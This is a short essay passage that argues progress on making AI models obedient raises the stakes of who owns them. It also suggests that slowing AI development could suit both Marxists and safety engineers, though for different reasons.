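Progress on one problem can also make the other more serious. An obedient model lets its owner use everything it can do, so the better engineers get at making models obedient, the more it matters who owns them. This applies to public owners too. If a state came to need its citizens as little as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns it could, their shares might be their only influence over it.

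Slowing down gives people time to work on either problem, so followers of Marx and safety engineers could both support it. They would disagree about how much it had achieved. If Anthropic uses its six weeks well, its next model may be safer as a result, but the labeller's contract will not have changed.
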